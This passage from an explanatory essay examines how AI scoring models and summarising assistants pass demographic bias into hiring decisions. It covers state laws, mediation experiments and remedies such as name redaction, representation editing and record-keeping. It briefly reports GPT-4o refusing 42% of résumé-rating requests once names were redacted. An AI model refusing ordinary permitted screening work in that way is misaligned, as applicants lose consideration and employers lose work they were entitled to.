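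An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on employees or applicants. It defines AI to include systems that generate content or recommendations, and it requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring. The amendment has no exemption for human review, but it does not itself require employers to keep scores or summaries.

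Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026. Mills describes it as the strictest on employer liability, because it states that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. This may change little in practice, since employers already can't avoid responsibility under federal law by delegating hiring. Connecticut's law covers a score, classification or recommendation that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. It could be difficult to prove that one sentence in a summary did so.

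In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower statute. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including those about jobs and loans. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

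The remaining requirements are mostly about information. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that suppliers must tell users about a tool's intended uses and the types of data involved. Employers and lenders must give notice, explain decisions, offer meaningful human review and keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026).

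| State | In force | Covers tools that only assist a person? | Records of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Yes, if they facilitate a decision | Four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Yes | No new duty in the amendment |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Yes, if they are a substantial factor | Disclosure duties from October 2027 |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Yes, if they materially influence a decision | Three years |

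The records matter even where a law doesn't require an audit. Recruiters' notes alone may show no sign of the scores, but an expert who also had the scores and summaries could check whether recruiters ever departed from them.

### Human review as a safeguard and as an exit

There are good reasons for the law to treat a reviewed score differently from an automatic rejection. A recruiter can notice that a model misread a résumé, ask about a career break, or interview someone with a low score. If the same duties applied to every tool used in a decision, employers would have less reason to pay for careful review. They might also face audits of ordinary software, which is the problem Lin's spreadsheet example was meant to avoid. Workday also fairly points out that customers can turn its features off or ignore them, and that a supplier does not control what a recruiter does with a rating.

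But an exemption for human review rewards employers for appearing to decide independently of the score, and people in the experiments described earlier often followed biased advice. An employer could avoid an audit by adding a quick human check and recording that the score was only one consideration, and still reject the same people.

California's privacy regulations try to distinguish the two kinds of review. From January 2027, they impose notice and other duties on businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. A business avoids those duties only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

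A recruiter who reads "limited match" and never opens the résumé would fail this test. One who reads the whole file could pass it without knowing that two years out of work had lowered the applicant's score by 10 points. It is debatable whether that recruiter knows how to interpret the output, since the assistant's text does not include the rule that produced it. An employer that wants to rely on human review would be in a stronger position if it showed the recruiter the deduction as well as the phrase.

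## Testing the whole chain and changing its design

A single experiment could show how scores, summaries and readers interact, which separate audits of each cannot. Researchers would prepare four versions of each résumé in a set, combining a man's or a woman's name with either the score the upstream model typically gives men or the lower score it typically gives women. The assistant would summarise all four versions, and recruiters would decide whom to interview, with no recruiter seeing two versions of the same résumé.

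The researchers would also assign recruiters at random to see the score alone, the summary alone, or both. The score-only group would be the baseline for judging whether the summary passes on, amplifies or narrows a disparity. Decisions by the group that sees both would show whether recruiters count the same information twice.

### Splitting a gap between the score and the assistant

Let Y(g, s) be the share of applicants recruiters select when the assistant sees group signal g and score s. The signal g is 0 for a man's name and 1 for a woman's name, and s0 and s1 are the typical scores for men and women. The table gives invented results for recruiters who read only the summary.

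| | Men's typical score (s0) | Women's typical score (s1) |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name (0) | 50% | 41% |
| Woman's name (1) | 47% | 36% |

In practice, men would arrive with s0 and women with s1, so recruiters would select 50% of men and 36% of women. The experiment splits that gap into two parts:

Y(1, s1) − Y(0, s0) = [Y(1, s1) − Y(1, s0)] + [Y(1, s0) − Y(0, s0)]

−0.14 = −0.11 − 0.03.

Only the score changes in the first bracket, so 11 points of the gap came through the score. Only the name changes in the second, so the assistant added 3 points.

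Suppose recruiters who see the bare score select 50% of men and 40% of women. In that case, the summaries widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 14 and lowered the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.72.

The split depends partly on which change comes first. If the name changes first, the table gives 5 points for the name and 9 for the score. Averaging the two orders gives 4 and 10, which attributes the whole 4-point increase to the name. A difference of a point or two between the parts therefore means little.

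The same table can be used to predict the effects of two repairs. If the upstream model gave women the men's typical score, recruiters would select 47% of women, for a ratio of 0.94. If the assistant instead treated every applicant as it treats men, recruiters would select 41% of women, for a ratio of 0.82.

An assistant can also hide a biased score by favouring the group that the score disadvantages. If recruiters selected 61% of women with s0 and 50% of women with s1, the overall gap would be zero, even though the lower score still reduced women's selection rate by 11 points. This could happen because many newer models favour women when they score applicants directly.

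### Assumptions behind the split

The calculation assumes the assistant accepts each score as genuine. If a strong résumé arrives with a very low score, the assistant may question the mismatch, and the result would then understate the score's usual influence. Using a single typical score for each group is also a simplification. A real experiment should draw from the full range of scores each group receives.

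Recruiters must learn the applicant's group only through the assistant's text. If they can see the applicant's name, the second bracket includes their own reaction to the name. A fixed number of interview places is also a problem, because choosing one applicant lowers another's chances.

The four versions of a résumé also share the same career history, so the experiment, like a name-swap test, would miss the harm to women from an assistant that criticises every career break. Measuring that harm requires real applicants' files.

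Small effects take large samples to detect. Under the usual statistical standards, and assuming independent decisions, detecting the score's 11-point effect would take about 300 decisions for each version, while detecting the assistant's 3-point effect would take more than 4,000. This helps explain why researchers often use language models as simulated recruiters.

### Causal mediation in résumé screening

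Statisticians call this kind of calculation causal mediation analysis. The score is a mediator, meaning it carries part of one variable's effect to another. The first bracket is the natural indirect effect, which passes through the score, and the second is the natural direct effect, which does not.

With ordinary company records, the method also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the score and the decision. For example, a recruiter may know about a strong referral that also raised the applicant's score. Assigning scores at random avoids this problem.

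In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied the method to models that score résumés from 0 to 100. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population data to keep realistic links between race, sex, education, experience, names and home states. They divided the indirect effect into a path through education and experience, which an employer might defend as job-related, and a path through names and addresses.

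In 6 of 120 tests, direct and indirect effects in opposite directions roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have found nothing wrong. In 53 tests, qualifications and demographic proxies both had significant effects.

Yu and colleagues also found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumés did not state race or sex. They conclude that the models inferred these traits from other details. That result is hard to interpret, because a model can infer a trait only from something in the résumé, and the researchers had already assigned names and addresses to the indirect path. They had also grouped rare values of some variables, so some of the "direct" effect may be proxy information lost in the grouping. They have not yet tested whether the method recovers a bias of known size.

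### How close existing experiments come

No published study appears to have followed a biased score through a generated summary to a human decision. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, but its experiment has no upstream score and a language model makes the decisions.

The researchers generated 250 résumés for social workers and gave each one a white, Black, Hispanic and Asian name in turn. Five small language models summarised the résumés, and another model decided whom to interview. They first checked the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference text. Each model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other, and Llama 2 7B had the highest average overall.

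An employer might therefore have chosen Llama 2 7B as both the best summariser and a fair one. But the decision-making model selected white applicants about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants when it used Llama's summaries. With summaries by Gemma 2 2B, the largest gap was under 2 points.

One pair of summaries suggests why the standard measure, ROUGE, missed the problem. Another model, Qwen 2, summarised the same résumé under the names John Harris and Diego Hernandez. Both summaries mentioned interpersonal skills, but the Harris version was longer and more positive and also mentioned communication skills. The decision-making model selected Harris for an interview and rejected Hernandez, although the Hernandez summary had the higher ROUGE score. Comparing summaries by length, sentiment and job-related keywords did identify Gemma as a fairer choice.

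The researchers then hid the names from Llama 2 and showed them only to the decision-making model, whose choices became significantly less biased. They concluded that the summaries were probably the main source of the discrimination. The experiment uses the same logic as the split above, but Zollo and colleagues do not present it as a realistic simulation of hiring.

Wilson and colleagues varied the bias in an AI's recommendations, and their experiment is a template for testing the human stage. Adding a generated summary to that design and varying the score behind it would test the whole chain.

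### Which source each change can reach

A change to one step usually leaves bias from the others in place.

| Change | Source of bias it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names | Reactions to names by the assistant and recruiter | Possible refusals by the model |
| Instruct the assistant to avoid bias | The assistant's reaction to group signals | Almost none, but results are unreliable |
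| Edit the assistant's internal representations | The assistant's reaction to group signals | Access to the model's weights, and some loss of ability |
| Separate facts from evaluation | The assistant's wording | More reading for the recruiter |
| Show uncertainty and known group gaps | The recruiter's reliance on the score | Extra reviews, which may fall mostly on one group |
| Record the recruiter's view first | The recruiter's reliance on the score and summary | The recruiter's time |
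| Rerun the assistant | Instability in the assistant's text | Extra computing and reviews |
| Correct the upstream model | The score | Better training records and data on applicants' groups |

### Names and other clues

Hiding names works well when the name is the only clue to a candidate's gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models rated Japanese résumés from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names, and rated women 0.16 points higher on average. Automatically redacting the names removed nearly all of this advantage in the four models that the researchers could analyse.

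The experiment almost guaranteed that result, because removing the names made the men's and women's résumés identical. But the fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. An employer that ignored the refusals could lose applicants for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

Real résumés contain other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from résumés without names, and could do so from the applicant's languages alone. To identify gender well, the model needed activities, volunteering and hobbies. When résumés differed only in the languages listed, all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

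An employer could remove hobbies without losing much, but languages are a useful skill in many jobs. Photographs are easier to do without. In 8 of 20 comparisons by Yu and colleagues, adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of race or sex on the score. Removing these details does not change a score that already includes a penalty for years out of work.

### Instructions and edits inside the model

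Telling a model to ignore gender is easier than removing names but had little effect in the Japanese experiment. The women's advantage was 0.14 points with the instruction, and the change was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B showed a significant preference for women only with the instruction. The researchers tried one wording, so another might work better.

Instructions against bias can also work in a simple test and fail in realistic use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested four such instructions on models making hiring decisions from résumés. The models showed little bias when the prompt contained few other details. But when the prompt resembled a real company's, the instructions did not prevent the large gaps in interview rates described earlier.

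The researchers then edited the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. They used a separate set of examples to find the direction in which these numbers differed between groups, such as Black and white applicants. For each new application, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

new v = v + (b − v·u)u.

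Here v is the application's list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the application's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 2 and 6, the edit moves every application to 4, whether it started at 1 or 7.

This usually reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when an applicant's college, rather than their name, suggested race. Performance on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

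An employer can make this edit only if it can access the model's weights, which excludes most leading commercial models. The edit targets the model's representation of race or sex, so it may not affect a general tendency to rate candidates lower for career breaks, and it does not correct a biased score.

Any such fix needs testing on every decision the assistant influences. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. A fix that removed the hiring advantage could still leave women with lower pay recommendations.

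### Separating facts from evaluation

Nghiem and colleagues suggest using a validated extraction tool to produce the factual sentences, which stayed largely accurate in their audit, and writing the evaluation in a second step. They did not test this design.

Separating fact extraction from evaluation could also limit a score's influence if the extraction tool never receives the score. The tool would then choose the same facts for the payroll applicant whether the score was 85 or 55. The recruiter could read those facts before reading an evaluation that uses the score. But a tool that always lists career breaks would still put women at a disadvantage, so the employer would have to decide which facts belong in every summary.

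### Showing uncertainty

A summary can make a doubtful score look certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares two remedies: withholding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker, and showing them with a warning. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If p is the predicted probability that a borrower will repay, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns one outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it assigns each outcome 50%. A lender that set the threshold at 0.8 would treat any probability between about 24% and 76% as uncertain.

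A neutral threshold can affect groups unequally. Suppose a lender has poor records for one group, so 40% of predictions for that group are uncertain, compared with 15% for everyone else. Withholding uncertain predictions would send a much larger share of that group to manual review, which is slower and may depend on the loan officer. Some of the uncertainty may also be an error that better calibration of the upstream model would fix.

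The paper argues that a warning is easier to defend under Britain's Equality Act because the decision-maker still sees the prediction, but it leaves open whether warnings improve decisions. An employer or lender that uses warnings should display them separately from the assistant's summary, which might omit them.

### Showing known group gaps

A recruiter could also see how the upstream model's errors differ between groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 48 non-experts making simulated parole decisions. Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias and the features behind it. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the recommendations right exactly half the time.

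They calculated the difference between each participant's rates of denying parole to Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average difference fell significantly when participants saw the chart. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. For someone who tosses a fair coin for n candidates of each race, the expected gap is

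(2n choose n) / 4ⁿ.

| Condition | Decisions | Average racial gap, percentage points | Expected gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The coin tosses reproduce almost the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly, but the coin tosses match the results too closely to ignore. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The study therefore offers little evidence that showing people an AI's bias makes their decisions fairer. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would be a much better test.

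### Recording the recruiter's view first

An employer can ask recruiters to rate an applicant before they see the score or summary. Suppose a recruiter gives the payroll applicant 80, sees the score of 55 and changes the rating to 70. The recruiter has moved 10 of the 25 points towards the score, which implies a reliance of

(70 − 80) / (55 − 80) = 0.4.

Across many applicants, these records would show whether the AI widened the gap between men and women or whether recruiters' own ratings were already unequal. They would also make it harder for a recruiter to mistake the assistant's view for their own. But a recruiter who must read the whole file first loses much of the time a summary saves. An employer could limit the extra reading by requiring first ratings for only a random sample of applicants.

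Wilson and colleagues tested a different way to prepare reviewers by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening. The test uses reaction times to measure how readily people link two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking it first increased by up to 13% the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. This could offset bias that follows a stereotype, but it would not show a recruiter which scores were wrong.

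### Rerunning the assistant

Rerunning the assistant on the same file can reveal unstable summaries and doesn't require knowing the applicant's group. In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, this check caught most of the files whose wording changed unusually with the name, but it flagged about a fifth of all files.

An employer would probably need several reruns to match that result. The audit reran the assistant on each file under eight names, while an employer has only the applicant's real name. By definition, a single rerun exceeds the audit's threshold only 5% of the time. Sending a fifth of all files to a person would also be expensive. The check also cannot detect an assistant that repeats the same bias every time.

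### Correcting the upstream model

If most of a gap comes through the score, it is best fixed in the upstream model. In the earlier employment example, correcting the women's ratings and retraining the model would remove the penalty for years out of work. Every later step, including the assistant's explanation, would then start from equal scores.

It is hard to tell which ratings are wrong. The employer would need data on employees' sex and evidence of performance that did not depend on the same managers. Deleting the feature for years out of work is easier, but salary or another related feature could still reproduce part of the penalty.

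### Records an auditor needs

An auditor can trace a disparity only if the employer or lender keeps the output of every step for each applicant:

- **Score.** The record should include the upstream model's version, the contribution of each feature and the margin of error.
- **Prompt.** The auditor needs the complete text, including the applicant's file and any description of the company, because such descriptions brought back bias that instructions had appeared to remove.
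- **Model version and settings.** Gao and colleagues found that racial bias changed direction between older and newer models. Zollo and colleagues warn that changing the settings that control randomness can also alter the results of fairness tests.
- **Text.** The employer should keep the summary exactly as the recruiter saw it, as well as any earlier drafts.
- **Decision.** The record should show who decided, when, whether they opened the file, and any rating they gave before seeing the AI's output.

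The auditor also needs data on applicants' race and sex, where the law allows the employer to collect it. The employer can store this data separately, where neither the recruiter nor the assistant can access it.

With these records, an auditor can change the name or score in a stored prompt, rerun the assistant and compare the summaries. The test does not require new recruiters, but it cannot show how people would have responded to the changed text. It works only while the same model version is available, so an employer that expects its supplier to retire a model should run these tests beforehand and keep the results.
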